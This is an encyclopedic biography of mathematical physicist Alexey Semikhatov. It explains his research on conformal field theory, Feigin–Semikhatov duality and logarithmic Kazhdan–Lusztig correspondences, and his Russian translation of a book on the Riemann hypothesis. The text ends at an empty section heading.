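# Alexey Semikhatov: mathematical physicist, author and science host

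## Education, the Lebedev Institute and research up to 2004

Alexey Mikhailovich Semikhatov (born 1959) is a Russian mathematical physicist at the Lebedev Physical Institute (FIAN) of the Russian Academy of Sciences in Moscow. He studies two-dimensional conformal field theory and the infinite-dimensional algebras that underlie it. In Russia he is much better known as a translator, author and host of science programmes.

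He graduated from the physics faculty of Moscow State University and in 1994 defended a doctoral thesis on conformal and topological field theories and integrable systems, according to Cool Connections' undated profile *Alexei Semikhatov*. This degree, the Russian doctorate of sciences, ranks above the candidate of sciences, which is roughly equivalent to a Western PhD. It requires a second, weightier thesis, usually after years of independent research. Math-Net.Ru's database entry *Semikhatov, Aleksei Mikhailovich* lists both this degree and the title of professor.

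His connection with the Lebedev Institute goes back at least to 1992. A preprint of that year with the physicist Beatriz Gato-Rivera, *d≤1∪d≥25 and Constrained KP Hierarchy from BRST Invariance*, carries the address of the institute's theory division, and a longer joint paper from December adds CERN in Geneva. Recent sources differ on his later posts. ITMO.NEWS, in *Three popular science books*, written after September 2022, calls him a leading research associate in the Tamm Theory Department. Startup Village's *Alexey Semikhatov*, a profile from 2023 or later, describes him as head of the Laboratory of the Theory of Fundamental Interactions. He could have held both posts, since the first is a research grade and the second a managerial position. But the institute's own list as of June 2026, *Ученый совет Отделения теоретической физики*, shows him only as a member of the theoretical physics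 division's academic council, so his headship of the laboratory remains unconfirmed.

### Some vocabulary

A quantum field theory predicts correlation functions, which measure how strongly fluctuations at different points depend on each other. In a conformal field theory (CFT), these functions keep their form under every transformation that preserves angles, including changes of scale. Physicists use CFTs to describe materials exactly at a phase transition, where fluctuations of all sizes occur at once, and the surface a string sweeps out in string theory.

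Two dimensions are special. In three or more, the angle-preserving transformations depend on finitely many parameters (shifts, rotations, rescalings and a few others). In the plane, any analytic function of the complex coordinate $z$ preserves angles wherever its derivative is not zero, so there are infinitely many independent ways to deform the plane. For each whole number $n$, positive or negative, there is a generator $L_n$ that moves $z$ by an amount proportional to $z^{n+1}$. In the quantum theory these generators obey

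$$[L_m, L_n] = (m-n)L_{m+n} + \frac{c}{12}(m^3-m)\,\delta_{m+n,0},$$

where the last term is present only if $m+n=0$. This is the Virasoro algebra, and the number $c$ is the central charge. Very roughly, $c$ counts degrees of freedom: a single free bosonic field has $c=1$, and the Ising model of a magnet at its critical temperature has $c=1/2$.

A representation is a way for the algebra to act on a space of states. The usual kind starts from one state that every $L_n$ with positive $n$ sends to zero and that $L_0$ multiplies by a number $h$, the conformal weight. Acting on this state with $L_{-1}$, $L_{-2}$ and so on builds a tower of further states. For most values of $h$ the tower is irreducible, meaning that no smaller part of it is closed under the action. At special values it contains a "null" state, which behaves like the bottom of a new tower. In the Ising model, the tower with $h=1/2$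 has a null state two steps up, given by applying $L_{-1}^2-\tfrac43L_{-2}$ to the starting state. Physicists set each null state to zero, which gives a differential equation for the correlation functions. These "decoupling equations" are a large part of why two-dimensional models are exactly solvable.

Many theories have more symmetry than the Virasoro algebra. The affine Lie algebra $sl(2)$ has one copy of the $2\times2$ matrices of trace zero for every integer, plus a central term whose size is the level $k$. A W-algebra contains the Virasoro algebra and further generators, and the commutator of two generators may involve products of generators, which a Lie algebra does not allow.

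### The KP hierarchy

The title of the thesis closely matches the work with Gato-Rivera. The KP (Kadomtsev–Petviashvili) hierarchy is an infinite family of compatible nonlinear equations, the first of which describes long waves on shallow water. Each solution depends on infinitely many "times" $t_1, t_2, \dots$ and is encoded in a single function $\tau$. Around 1990, physicists studying random surfaces as a simplified model of quantum gravity found that their answers were $\tau$ functions of this kind that also satisfied $\mathsf{L}_p\tau=0$ for every $p\ge-1$. The $\mathsf{L}_p$ are differential operators in the times, and they obey the Virasoro commutation relations.

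What was unclear was how the times could have any meaning inside a conformal field theory on a surface. Gato-Rivera and Semikhatov (1992), in *Singular Vectors and Topological Theories from Virasoro Constraints via the Kontsevich-Miwa Transform*, answered with a change of variables,

$$t_r=\frac1r\sum_j n_j z_j^{-r}.$$

Points $z_j$ in the complex plane replace the times, and the function $\tau$ becomes a correlation function of fields at those points. Each field comes from a minimal model (one of the simplest CFTs), "dressed" with an extra scalar field under which it has charge $n_j$. The constraints on $\tau$ become decoupling equations for null states. The two physicists note in a footnote that the argument is incomplete. They show that the decoupling equations are consistent with the KP evolution, but do not prove that the resulting correlation function satisfies the bilinear equations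 that define a KP solution.

The shorter paper, which came out in a journal in 1993, explains where the dressing comes from. The starting point is a topological algebra, in which one generator $Q$ satisfies $Q^2=0$. Physical states are those that $Q$ annihilates, and any state of the form $Q(\dots)$ counts as zero; this is BRST invariance. Gato-Rivera and Semikhatov split the algebra into matter, a scalar and "ghosts" (auxiliary fields that cancel unphysical degrees of freedom) in two different ways. With ghosts of central charge $-26$ they recovered the standard description of matter coupled to two-dimensional gravity. With ghosts of central charge $-2$ they obtained the dressing that leads to the KP constraints. In both cases the central charge $d$ of the matter depends on the central charge $c$ of the topological algebra through

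$$d=\frac{(c+1)(c+6)}{c-3}.$$

For real $c$ this gives only $d\le1$ or $d\ge25$, which explains the paper's odd title. Each value except the two end points comes from two values of $c$. The Ising value $d=1/2$, for instance, comes from both $c=-3/2$ and $c=-5$. The abstract describes the link between the KP constraints, minimal models and BRST invariance as a direct relation, "presumably an equivalence".

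### From N=2 supersymmetry to sl(2)

The topological algebra is a slightly modified ("twisted") form of the N=2 superconformal algebra, which extends the Virasoro algebra by one current of weight 1 and two fermionic supercurrents of weight 3/2. Semikhatov spent much of the following decade studying its representations. Math-Net.Ru lists a long 1997 article, a two-part 1999 study that constructs the unitary representations from free fields (the second part with the mathematician Boris Feigin), and a 2001 paper with Feigin and Ilya Tipunin.

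The main idea in this work is that the N=2 algebra and affine $sl(2)$ carry much the same information, although one contains fermions and the other does not. Half of this was already familiar. In the 1980s Kazama and Suzuki had a recipe that, in its simplest case, takes affine $sl(2)$ at level $k$, adds a pair of free fermions and divides out one current that acts on both. Affine $sl(2)$ has central charge $3k/(k+2)$, the fermions add 1 and the division removes 1, so the result is an N=2 algebra with

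$$c=\frac{3k}{k+2}.$$

Feigin, Semikhatov and Tipunin observed that the construction can be reversed. In *Duality of subregular W-algebras and principal W-superalgebras* (2020), Creutzig, Genra and Nakatsuka call this observation "remarkable" and credit it with a lot of later progress on N=2 representations.

At $k=1$, the central charge is 1, and one free boson $\varphi$ is enough for the whole of affine $sl(2)$: its raising and lowering currents are the exponentials $e^{\pm i\sqrt2\varphi}$. An exponential $e^{i\alpha\varphi}$ has weight $\alpha^2/2$, so these have weight 1, as currents should. The two fermions are exponentials $e^{\pm i\chi}$ of a second boson, with weight 1/2. Multiplying a current by a fermion gives $e^{i(\sqrt2\varphi+\chi)}$, which has the weight of a supercurrent, $1+\tfrac12=\tfrac32$, and involves only the combination $\varphi'=(\sqrt2\varphi+\chi)/\sqrt3$. Dividing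 out the perpendicular combination leaves one boson with the supercurrents $e^{\pm i\sqrt3\varphi'}$, which generate the N=2 algebra at $c=1$. To reverse the construction, one adds a boson whose kinetic term has the opposite sign. Its basic exponentials have weight $-1/2$, so multiplying the supercurrents by them gives weight $\tfrac32-\tfrac12=1$ again.

The relation also helps explain the KP paper. The expression $3k/(k+2)$ approaches the forbidden value $c=3$ but never reaches it at finite $k$. Substituting $c=3k/(k+2)$ into the formula for $d$ gives $d=13-6(k+2)-6/(k+2)$, the central charge of the Virasoro algebra obtained from affine $sl(2)$ by Hamiltonian reduction, which sets some of the currents to constants and keeps what is compatible with those constraints.

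Semikhatov also published on the quantisation of gauge theories, whose equations use more variables than there are physical degrees of freedom. BRST methods handle the extra variables by adding ghosts and an operator $Q$, much as above. He wrote with Maxim Grigoriev on the "triplectic" geometry behind one version of these methods (2000), and with Igor Batalin, a founder of the modern formalism, on associativity in the operator quantisation of gauge theories (2003).

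### The Feigin–Semikhatov duality

In January 2004 Feigin and Semikhatov, in *$W^{(2)}_n$ algebras*, placed affine $sl(2)$ at the start of a new series. Two of its currents, raising and lowering, generate the rest of it. The algebra $W_n^{(2)}$ likewise has two generating fields, $\mathcal E_n$ and $\mathcal F_n$, but of weight $n/2$, and their product has a singularity of order $n$ when the two points meet. The case $n=2$ is affine $sl(2)$, and $n=3$ is an algebra that Bershadsky and Polyakov had found earlier. The central charge is

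$$c_n(k)=-\frac{\big((k+n)(n-1)-n\big)\big((k+n)(n-2)n-n^2+1\big)}{k+n}.$$

For $n=2$ the first bracket is $k$ and the second is $-3$, which gives back $3k/(k+2)$.

Feigin and Semikhatov constructed the algebras in two ways. In one, they started from free fields and kept everything that commutes with a quantum group, a deformed symmetry algebra of the kind Semikhatov mainly studied after 2005. In the other, they started from the affine superalgebra $sl(n|1)$, which has both bosonic and fermionic generators, and kept what commutes with its $sl(n)$ part, up to a correction by one free field. The levels $k$ and $k'$ in the two constructions satisfy $(k+n-1)(k'+n-1)=1$, so when one is large the other is close to $1-n$.

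Later mathematicians restated this in terms of Hamiltonian reduction. To reduce affine $sl(n)$ one first chooses a nilpotent matrix, that is, one with some power equal to zero. If it consists of a single Jordan block, the resulting W-algebra is "principal"; if it has one block of size $n-1$ and one of size 1, the W-algebra is "subregular". The duality compares the subregular W-algebra of $sl(n)$ at level $k$ with the principal W-superalgebra of $sl(n|1)$ at level $\ell$. Each contains a Heisenberg algebra, which is the algebra of one free current. Keep only what commutes with that current (the Heisenberg coset). The duality is the statement that the two cosets coincide when

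$$(k+n)(\ell+n-1)=1.$$

For $n=2$ both blocks have size 1, so the nilpotent matrix is zero and the subregular W-algebra is affine $sl(2)$ itself. The principal W-superalgebra of $sl(2|1)$ is the N=2 algebra, with central charge $-3(2\ell+1)$. The level relation is now $\ell+1=1/(k+2)$, which again gives $3k/(k+2)$. At $k=2$, for example, both algebras have central charge 3/2. Removing the free current from each subtracts 1 and leaves 1/2, the central charge of the Ising model.

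Feigin and Semikhatov presented the link between their two constructions as a theorem. For the free-field construction, they wrote that they believed, without proof, that $\mathcal E_n$ and $\mathcal F_n$ generate everything that commutes with the quantum group. Creutzig and colleagues call the operator calculations impressive but hold that these do not establish any isomorphism. They treat the result as a two-part conjecture, consisting of the duality just stated and the description of the same coset through affine $sl(n|1)$.

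They proved the first part in 2020. They described both W-algebras inside free-field algebras, as the set of fields that certain "screening" operators annihilate, and then matched the operators on one side with those on the other. The duality holds for every $k$ except $-n$ and $-n(n-2)/(n-1)$. At the second value, the Heisenberg current commutes with itself and no longer generates a Heisenberg algebra. They also extended the Kazama–Suzuki recipe and its inverse to all $n$, so that each full algebra, not just its coset, can be recovered from the other. This yielded many new rational superalgebras, which have finitely many irreducible representations and whose other representations all split into these. They left the second part of the conjecture for later, although the case $n=3$ already had a proof that relied on Feigin and Semikhatov's explicit calculations. They also mention a very different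 proof of the conjecture elsewhere.

As $k$ approaches the excluded level $-n$, the dual level $\ell$ goes to infinity, and the superalgebra simplifies to one generated by two fermionic free fields. Creutzig, Dai and Song (2026), in *Feigin-Semikhatov duality at the critical level*, proved that a version of the duality holds in this limit once one removes the centre of the subregular algebra, the part that commutes with everything. Free fields are much easier to handle, so Creutzig, Dai and Song could then fully work out the block of the subregular algebra's representations that contains the vacuum. Representations in this block do not always split into irreducible ones.

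## Logarithmic conformal field theory and quantum groups, from 2005

From 2005 Semikhatov worked mainly on logarithmic conformal field theories. In these theories some representations do not split into irreducible ones, whereas textbook conformal field theory mostly assumes that all of them do. With Boris Feigin, Ilya Tipunin and Azat Gainutdinov, he proposed that the representations of one family of these theories match those of a finite-dimensional quantum group. Others later corrected the quantum group, and two mathematicians proved the corrected version of the proposal in 2021.

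### Where the logarithms come from

The Virasoro generator $L_0$ rescales the plane. On a state of weight $h$, rescaling by a factor $\lambda$ normally just multiplies by $\lambda^h$. But suppose two states $\psi$ and $\omega$ have the same weight and

$$L_0\psi=h\psi,\qquad L_0\omega=h\omega+\psi.$$

Then $L_0$ has a Jordan block and cannot be diagonalized. Rescaling now gives $\lambda^{L_0}\omega=\lambda^h(\omega+\psi\log\lambda)$, and the logarithm also appears in the correlation functions. *A QFT for non-semisimple TQFT* (2021) traces the subject to work by Gurarie and by Rozansky and Saleur in the early 1990s.

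The simplest example has central charge $-2$. It contains a field $\mu$ of weight $-1/8$, whose null state is $(L_{-1}^2-\tfrac12L_{-2})\mu$. Once some simple powers are out of the way, the decoupling equation for the correlation function of four $\mu$'s reads

$$x(1-x)F''+(1-2x)F'-\tfrac14F=0,$$

where $x$ is the cross-ratio of the four points. Near $x=0$ an equation like this usually has two solutions $x^a$ and $x^b$, one for each kind of field that can appear when two $\mu$'s meet. Here both exponents are 0, so the second solution behaves like $\log x$. The two fields are the identity and a partner of the same weight, and $L_0$ mixes them as above.

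Two standard tools then stop working. The character of a representation, $\chi(\tau)=\mathrm{Tr}\,e^{2\pi i\tau(L_0-c/24)}$, counts its states by weight. The number $\tau$ describes the shape of a torus, and $\tau+1$ and $-1/\tau$ describe the same torus, so a theory should be compatible with both substitutions, which generate the modular group $SL(2,\mathbb Z)$. In a rational theory, where representations split into irreducible ones, these substitutions turn the characters into linear combinations of each other. The Verlinde formula uses the matrix for $\tau\to-1/\tau$ to diagonalise the fusion matrices, which record the representations that appear in the product of two others. In a logarithmic theory, the substitutions can turn a character into a function that is not a linear combination of characters, and some of the fusion matrices cannot be diagonalised.

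### The triplet algebra

The triplet W-algebra $\mathcal W(p)$ exists for $p=2,3,\dots$ and has central charge

$$c=13-6p-\frac6p.$$

Besides the Virasoro algebra, $\mathcal W(p)$ contains three currents of weight $2p-1$. It first appeared in work by Kausch in the early 1990s. It can be built from a single free field $\varphi$ and a screening operator, the contour integral of $e^{\alpha_-\varphi}$ with $\alpha_-=-\sqrt{2/p}$. This operator commutes with the Virasoro algebra, and $\mathcal W(p)$ is the largest local algebra of fields that the operator annihilates. $\mathcal W(p)$ has $2p$ irreducible representations, $X^+(s)$ and $X^-(s)$ with $s$ running from 1 to $p$.

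### Quantum groups at a root of unity

The Lie algebra $sl(2)$ has a raising operator $E$, a lowering operator $F$ and a diagonal operator $H=[E,F]$. Its quantum group replaces $H$ by $K$, which plays the part of $q^H$:

$$KEK^{-1}=q^2E,\qquad KFK^{-1}=q^{-2}F,\qquad [E,F]=\frac{K-K^{-1}}{q-q^{-1}}.$$

As $q\to1$ this becomes $sl(2)$ again. For most values of $q$, the finite-dimensional representations look much like those of $sl(2)$, except that whole numbers $n$ in the formulas become $[n]=(q^n-q^{-n})/(q-q^{-1})$.

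At $q=e^{i\pi/p}$ this number is $\sin(\pi n/p)/\sin(\pi/p)$, so $[p]=0$. Coefficients that used to be nonzero now vanish, and many representations acquire smaller parts that do not split off. One can also consistently require

$$E^p=F^p=0,\qquad K^{2p}=1.$$

The result is the restricted quantum group. Its basis consists of the products $E^iK^jF^\ell$, with $p$ choices each for $i$ and $\ell$ and $2p$ for $j$, so its dimension is $2p^3$. A further rule, the coproduct, defines how it acts on a product of two representations. For $E$ this is $\Delta(E)=1\otimes E+E\otimes K$, which treats the two factors differently.

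### What the four physicists proved

In the 1990s Kazhdan and Lusztig proved that certain representations of affine Lie algebras match those of quantum groups, including the way they multiply. Feigin, Gainutdinov and colleagues, in *Modular group representations and fusion in logarithmic conformal field theories* (2005), divided a full correspondence of this kind into three claims:

- the two categories of representations are equivalent;
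- the fusion rules agree;
- the modular group acts in the same way on the functions attached to a torus and on the centre of the quantum group (the elements that commute with everything).

For rational theories one must first discard part of the quantum group's representation theory, so the quantum group is not unique. This step is unnecessary for $\mathcal W(p)$.

The paper proves the modular claim for every $p$. Under $\tau\to-1/\tau$ the $2p$ characters produce $p-1$ further functions, each of which is $\tau$ times a combination of characters. The characters and these functions together span a space of "extended characters" of dimension $3p-1$. The centre of the restricted quantum group has the same dimension, and a general construction gives it an action of the modular group, in which $\tau\to\tau+1$ corresponds essentially to multiplication by a central "ribbon element" $v$. This action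 is equivalent to the one on the extended characters. The four authors later identified $v$ with $e^{2\pi iL_0}$, so the Jordan blocks of $L_0$ appear as a nilpotent part of $v$.

In an earlier paper, Semikhatov, Tipunin, Fuchs and Hwang had generalised the Verlinde formula and obtained a candidate for the fusion rules. The 2005 paper proves that this candidate is the Grothendieck ring of the quantum group, which gives the irreducible pieces of each product but not how they fit together. At that time, however, fusion had been calculated directly only for $p=2$, and the equivalence of categories was a conjecture.

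### The case p = 2

Here $c=13-12-3=-2$, the example above, and $q=i$. The relations are $E^2=F^2=0$ and $K^4=1$, so the quantum group has dimension $2\cdot4\cdot2=16$. It has four irreducible representations:

| Representation | Dimension for the quantum group | $K$ on the top state | Lowest weight for $\mathcal W(2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X^+(1)$ | 1 | $1$ | $0$ |
| $X^+(2)$ | 2 | $i$ | $-1/8$ |
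| $X^-(1)$ | 1 | $-1$ | $1$ |
| $X^-(2)$ | 2 | $-i$ | $3/8$ |

The two-dimensional representations always split off, but the others can be glued together. This fits the last column, because all the weights in an unsplittable representation differ by whole numbers. One gluing, $P^+(1)$, has $X^+(1)$ at the top, two copies of $X^-(1)$ in the middle and another $X^+(1)$ at the bottom. In the field theory, the two copies of $X^+(1)$ contain the identity and its logarithmic partner. There is a similar representation $P^-(1)$. When the quantum group acts on itself by multiplication, it splits into one copy each of $P^+(1)$ and $P^-(1)$, which are four-dimensional, and two copies of each two-dimensional representation. The total dimension is $4+4+4+4=16$.

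The field $\mu$ belongs to $X^+(2)$. The formula in the paper gives

$$X^+(2)\cdot X^+(2)=2X^+(1)+2X^-(1),$$

which is the content of $P^+(1)$, as the logarithm in the four-point function suggests. The products $X^+(2)\cdot X^-(2)$ and $X^-(2)\cdot X^-(2)$ have the same right-hand side. So the difference $N=X^+(2)-X^-(2)$ is not zero, but $N^2=0$. A diagonal matrix with this property would have to vanish, so the ordinary Verlinde formula cannot produce these rules.

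The characters show the same trouble:

$$\chi_1^+(-1/\tau)=\tfrac14\big(\chi_2^+(\tau)-\chi_2^-(\tau)\big)-\tfrac{i\tau}{2}\big(\chi_1^+(\tau)-\chi_1^-(\tau)\big).$$

The explicit $\tau$ requires a fifth function in addition to the four characters. The centre also has dimension $3p-1=5$. Each two-dimensional representation accounts for one central element, and the pair $X^\pm(1)$ accounts for three, two of which are nilpotent.

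### The missing R-matrix

*Kazhdan-Lusztig correspondence for the representation category of the triplet W-algebra* (2006), the next paper by Feigin, Gainutdinov and colleagues, listed every indecomposable representation of the quantum group. There are infinitely many, although only $2p$ are irreducible, and some series depend on a continuous parameter. The hard part reduces to classifying pairs of matrices, a problem with a known answer. Listing the representations of $\mathcal W(p)$ directly would have been much harder.

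The paper also stated the equivalence of categories as a theorem for $p=2$ and as a conjecture for all $p$, about which there was "little doubt". In both cases, its claim that the equivalence respects products and braiding was too strong.

Braiding is a consistent way of swapping the factors in a product $V\otimes W$. In conformal field theory it comes from moving one field half a turn around another. For a quantum group it requires an element called an R-matrix, and a quantum group that has one is called quasitriangular. The restricted quantum group is not quasitriangular. Roughly, swapping states of weights $m$ and $n$ should give a factor $q^{mn/2}$, but $K$ determines $m$ only up to multiples of $2p$, and adding $2p$ to $m$ changes the factor by $(-1)^n$. A full turn gives $q^{mn}$, which this shift does not change, so the full turn is well defined even though the half turn is not. The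 full turn is also nondegenerate, a property called factorizability, and this was enough to obtain an action of the modular group.

In a footnote to their 2006 paper, the four physicists noted that the missing R-matrix exists in a slightly larger quantum group containing a square root of $K$. Semikhatov reviewed quantum groups of this kind in *Factorizable ribbon quantum groups in logarithmic conformal field theories* (2008). But the problem was more serious than they had thought, because for $p\ge3$ there are representations $U$ and $V$ for which $U\otimes V$ and $V\otimes U$ are not even isomorphic. For $p=2$ they always are, but Gainutdinov and Runkel proved in *Symplectic fermions and a quasi-Hopf algebra structure on $\bar U_i sl(2)$* (2015) that no choice of isomorphisms gives a braiding. The representations of $\mathcal W(p)$ do have a braiding. The original statement therefore holds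 only as a "linear" equivalence, which matches representations and the maps between them but not their products. Nagatomo and Tsuchiya proved this equivalence for all $p$.

### The repair and the proof

Gainutdinov and Runkel, who thank Semikhatov for comments on a draft, also fixed the problem for $p=2$. They kept the algebra but changed how $(U\otimes V)\otimes W$ is identified with $U\otimes(V\otimes W)$. Normally this identification just moves the brackets, but in a quasi-Hopf algebra an element $\Phi$ also acts. With a suitable $\Phi$, an R-matrix exists, and the result matches the braided category of symplectic fermions, a free-field description of the $c=-2$ theory.

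Creutzig, Gainutdinov and Runkel (2017), in *A quasi-Hopf algebra for the triplet vertex operator algebra*, found a version for every $p$. They noted that some such repair had to exist: the fusion rules of $\mathcal W(p)$ assign a whole-number dimension to each irreducible representation, and a general theorem then guarantees a quasi-Hopf algebra. Theirs has the same generators and relations, a new coproduct, and

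$$\Phi=1\otimes1\otimes1+e_1\otimes e_1\otimes(K^{-1}-1),\qquad e_1=\tfrac12(1-K^p).$$

The element $e_1$ selects the states on which $K^p=-1$. So $\Phi$ multiplies the third factor by $K^{-1}$ when the first two are both of this type, and otherwise acts as the identity. For $p=2$, the states of this type are those of the two-dimensional representations.

Gannon and Negron (2021) proved the full equivalence for every $p\ge2$ in *Quantum SL(2) and logarithmic vertex operator algebras at (p,1)-central charge*. They started from a larger, infinite-dimensional quantum group whose representations all come from products of a single two-dimensional representation. Mapping its category into another requires only choosing where that representation goes and checking a few conditions. They sent it to $X^+(2)$ on the triplet side, then passed from the larger quantum group to the corrected small one.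 The equivalence preserves products, braiding and the ribbon structure. They also proved similar statements for the Virasoro algebra at the same central charge and for the singlet algebra, a smaller relative of $\mathcal W(p)$. Creutzig, Lentner and Rupert (2023), in *An algebraic theory for logarithmic Kazhdan-Lusztig correspondences*, proved the singlet result by a different method, which reconstructs a complicated category from a simpler one inside it.

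### The (p,p′) models

In 2006 Semikhatov and his three co-authors also treated a two-parameter family. Each coprime pair $p,p'\ge2$ gives an ordinary minimal model with $c=13-6p/p'-6p'/p$, whose logarithmic extension consists of everything that two screening operators both annihilate. The case $(2,3)$ has $c=0$, which physicists associate with percolation. Its minimal model contains only the identity, so all nontrivial content comes from the extension.

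In this two-parameter family, the quantum group has $2pp'$ irreducible representations, while the W-algebra has these and the representations of the minimal model. For $(2,3)$ the numbers are 12 and 13. The modular group still acts in the same way on the quantum group's centre and on a suitable space of extended characters. Feigin and colleagues had suggested that the match for $\mathcal W(p)$ is so good because there is no underlying minimal model. In *A Tensor Category Construction of the $W_{p,q}$ Triplet Vertex Operator Algebra* (2025), McRae and Sopin rebuilt the two-parameter family's W-algebra without screening operators, from Virasoro representations that multiply like those of the group $PSL(2)$.

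### Heisenberg doubles and Nichols algebras

The correspondence told physicists about representations, but a field theory also has fields. Semikhatov looked for an algebra that could stand in for them on the quantum-group side. In an article of 2009 he proposed one with two generators and the relations

$$\partial z=(q-q^{-1})+q^{-2}z\partial,\qquad z^p=\partial^p=0,$$

on which the restricted quantum group acts. For $p=2$ this becomes $\partial z+z\partial=2i$ with $z^2=\partial^2=0$, the relations of a pair of fermions, and $c=-2$ is indeed the theory of symplectic fermions. He then derived this algebra from the Heisenberg double, a general construction that combines a Hopf algebra with its dual in much the way that quantum mechanics combines position and momentum.

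In *The Nichols algebra of screenings*, he and Tipunin proposed that the screening operators determine the whole algebraic side of the correspondence. If a generator $x$ has coproduct $x\otimes1+1\otimes x$ and swapping two copies of $x$ gives a factor $r$, then squaring the coproduct produces the cross term $(1+r)\,x\otimes x$. When $r=-1$, this term vanishes and $x^2$ behaves like a new independent generator. The Nichols algebra sets all such elements to zero, so $x^2=0$. If $r$ is a root of unity of order $p$, then $x^p=0$ instead. For the triplet screening, the swap gives $r=e^{i\pi\alpha_-^2}=e^{2\pi i/p}$, which explains the relation $E^p=0$ that had looked like an arbitrary choice.

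In a related 2012 paper listed on Math-Net.Ru, Semikhatov studied fusion in the category built from this one-generator Nichols algebra. He recovered the triplet fusion rules using a structure with full turns but no half turns, much as in the restricted quantum group. In 2013 he and Tipunin used Nichols algebras with two generators, at least one of them fermionic, to obtain logarithmic extensions of affine $sl(2)$ at fractional levels.

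### The programme in 2025 and 2026

Nichols algebras are now central to the subject. Lentner (2025) describes the general expectation in *Nichols algebras, tensor categories and logarithmic Kazhdan-Lusztig correspondences*. One starts with a well-understood algebra of fields, chooses some screening operators and keeps the fields they annihilate. The screenings generate a Nichols algebra, and a doubling procedure (the relative Drinfeld centre) should turn its representations into those of the algebra of remaining fields. The same procedure builds a quantum group from the half that contains $E$ and $K$.

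The triplet algebras are associated with $sl(2)$, and results for other Lie algebras are less complete. Lentner (2025), in *A conditional algebraic proof of the logarithmic Kazhdan-Lusztig correspondence*, proves the correspondence for all simply-laced Lie algebras (those whose roots all have the same length). He cites Semikhatov and Tipunin's work, along with his own, for identifying the algebra of screenings. The proof assumes that the representations of the W-algebra have a well-behaved product, with duals and the expected dimensions. Proving these assumptions is a difficult problem in analysis.

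*Affine $\mathfrak{sl}_2$ at admissible levels and quantum $\mathfrak{sl}_{2|1}$* (Creutzig and Lentner, 2026) gives a proof without such gaps for affine $sl(2)$ at every level $k=-2+u/v$ with $u$ and $v$ coprime and greater than 1. The partner of affine $sl(2)$ is a quantum version of the superalgebra $sl(2|1)$, modified so that its bosonic part splits while its fermionic part is unchanged. This is close to the subject of the 2013 paper. Creutzig and Lentner regard it as the smallest case of a programme for affine Lie algebras and W-algebras in general.

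*A $C_2$-cofinite non-rational principal $W$-algebra of type $D_4$* (2026) also establishes a new example outside the triplet family, with $c=-50$. Tipunin has continued to work on the original subject. In the Moscow seminar talk *Quantum groups in two-dimensional logarithmic conformal field theory*, Tipunin (2024) described how the triplet algebra emerges from a chain of quantum spins as the chain becomes very long.

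### Citations and the latest paper

In Math-Net.Ru's list, on a page dated 2024, the 2006 paper on the Kazhdan–Lusztig correspondence has 110 citations. The 2008 review is next, with 16, and all the other listed papers together have 70. These numbers understate Semikhatov's total citations because the list omits much of his work in foreign journals, including the 2005 paper on the modular group.

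Researchers who work on the correspondence rate the idea highly, even though its first version needed correcting. Creutzig, Lentner and Rupert call the expected link with quantum groups "a huge guide" for the study of logarithmic theories, because quantum groups are much easier to work with. *A Kazhdan-Lusztig correspondence for $L_{-\frac32}(\mathfrak{sl}_3)$* (2021) calls such correspondences "invaluable".

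The latest research paper by Semikhatov that could be traced dates from December 2015, though there may be later ones. In *Quantum walled Brauer algebra*, Semikhatov and Tipunin (2015) study an algebra of tangled strands joining two kinds of points, $m$ black and $n$ white. The algebra has dimension $(m+n)!$ and describes the operations that commute with a quantum group acting on a mixed product of its representations. They construct the algebra's representations for all values of the parameters and find families of commuting elements that could serve as conserved quantities in a chain of two alternating kinds of atoms.

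## Translations, television and prize juries

By the summer of 2010 Semikhatov had translated a book by the British-American writer John Derbyshire into Russian. It was almost certainly *Prime Obsession*, a popular account of the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic proved the hypothesis with its model Claude in November 2026, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the computer-checked proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Derbyshire described working with Semikhatov in an essay for *The New Criterion*, and *Derbyshire on Being Translated*, a post by the blogger Language Hat, quotes from it. The post does not name the book, but a reader's comment links to Derbyshire singing "the Riemann song" that the essay mentions. The date is also an inference, based on readers already knowing that the translation was out during a summer when peat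 was burning around Moscow. The Russian title is usually given as «Простая одержимость», but the publisher is unconfirmed.

### Translating the Riemann hypothesis

*Prime Obsession* alternates chapters of history with chapters of mathematics. The mathematics starts from the zeta function,

$$\zeta(s)=1+\frac1{2^s}+\frac1{3^s}+\cdots=\prod_p\frac1{1-p^{-s}},$$

where the product runs over all prime numbers $p$. The sum makes sense only when the real part of $s$ is greater than 1, but the function extends to every other complex number except $s=1$. It is zero at the negative even numbers and at infinitely many other points $\rho$. The Riemann hypothesis is that all these other zeros have real part $1/2$.

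The zeros matter because of a formula that Bernhard Riemann published in 1859. Let $J(x)$ count each prime up to $x$ as 1, each square of a prime as $1/2$, each cube as $1/3$ and so on. Then

$$J(x)=\mathrm{Li}(x)-\sum_\rho\mathrm{Li}(x^\rho)-\ln2+\int_x^\infty\frac{dt}{t(t^2-1)\ln t},$$

where $\mathrm{Li}$, the logarithmic integral, is a smooth function that roughly predicts the number of primes. For $x=1{,}000{,}000$ it gives about 78,628, while the true number is 78,498. Of the excess of 130, about 99 comes from the squares, cubes and higher powers in $J$, and nearly all the rest comes from the zeros. A zero with a larger real part would contribute a term that grows faster with $x$, so the hypothesis limits how irregular the primes can be.

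Derbyshire explains all this in chatty prose, with jokes and a comic song about the zeros, and a translator who could not follow the formula might easily spoil the explanation while tidying up a joke. Semikhatov is not a number theorist, but extending functions across the complex plane is routine in conformal field theory. The pun in the title also changes in translation. "Prime" in English can also mean "foremost", but the Russian term for a prime number literally means "simple number", so «Простая одержимость» can also be read as "a simple obsession".

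His footnotes went beyond mathematics. In one, which the blog Language Hat reproduces in English, he pointed out that educated Russians of the early twentieth century called the day before yesterday *tretievo dnia*, "the third day", counting today as the first. He added that the modern word, *pozavchera*, had once been thought common. A Russian friend told Derbyshire that the note showed the translator loved the language. One of the blog's readers, from the White Sea coast, instead remembered *tretievo dnia* as the common people's expression.

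According to another reader, Semikhatov also thought it was a mistake to call Ernst Johann von Biron, the favourite of the eighteenth-century Empress Anna, a German. The reader thought Derbyshire should have stood his ground, since Biron regarded himself as German and no Latvian state existed at the time. Language Hat agreed. The reader's objection seems right, but few translators check a mathematics book this closely. Language Hat calls Semikhatov "unusually scrupulous", and Derbyshire wrote of the two of them as people "endlessly fascinated by language, history, mathematics, music".

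Semikhatov may also have translated *Why Beauty Is Truth* («Истина и красота») by the British mathematician Ian Stewart, but this is unconfirmed. The book is closer to his own research because its subject is symmetry. Physics World's review *Reflecting symmetry* describes a history that runs from Babylonian quadratic equations to superstrings. It includes Évariste Galois, who showed that the symmetries among an equation's solutions determine whether they can be found with a formula that uses only arithmetic and roots.

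### Television, the museum and an award

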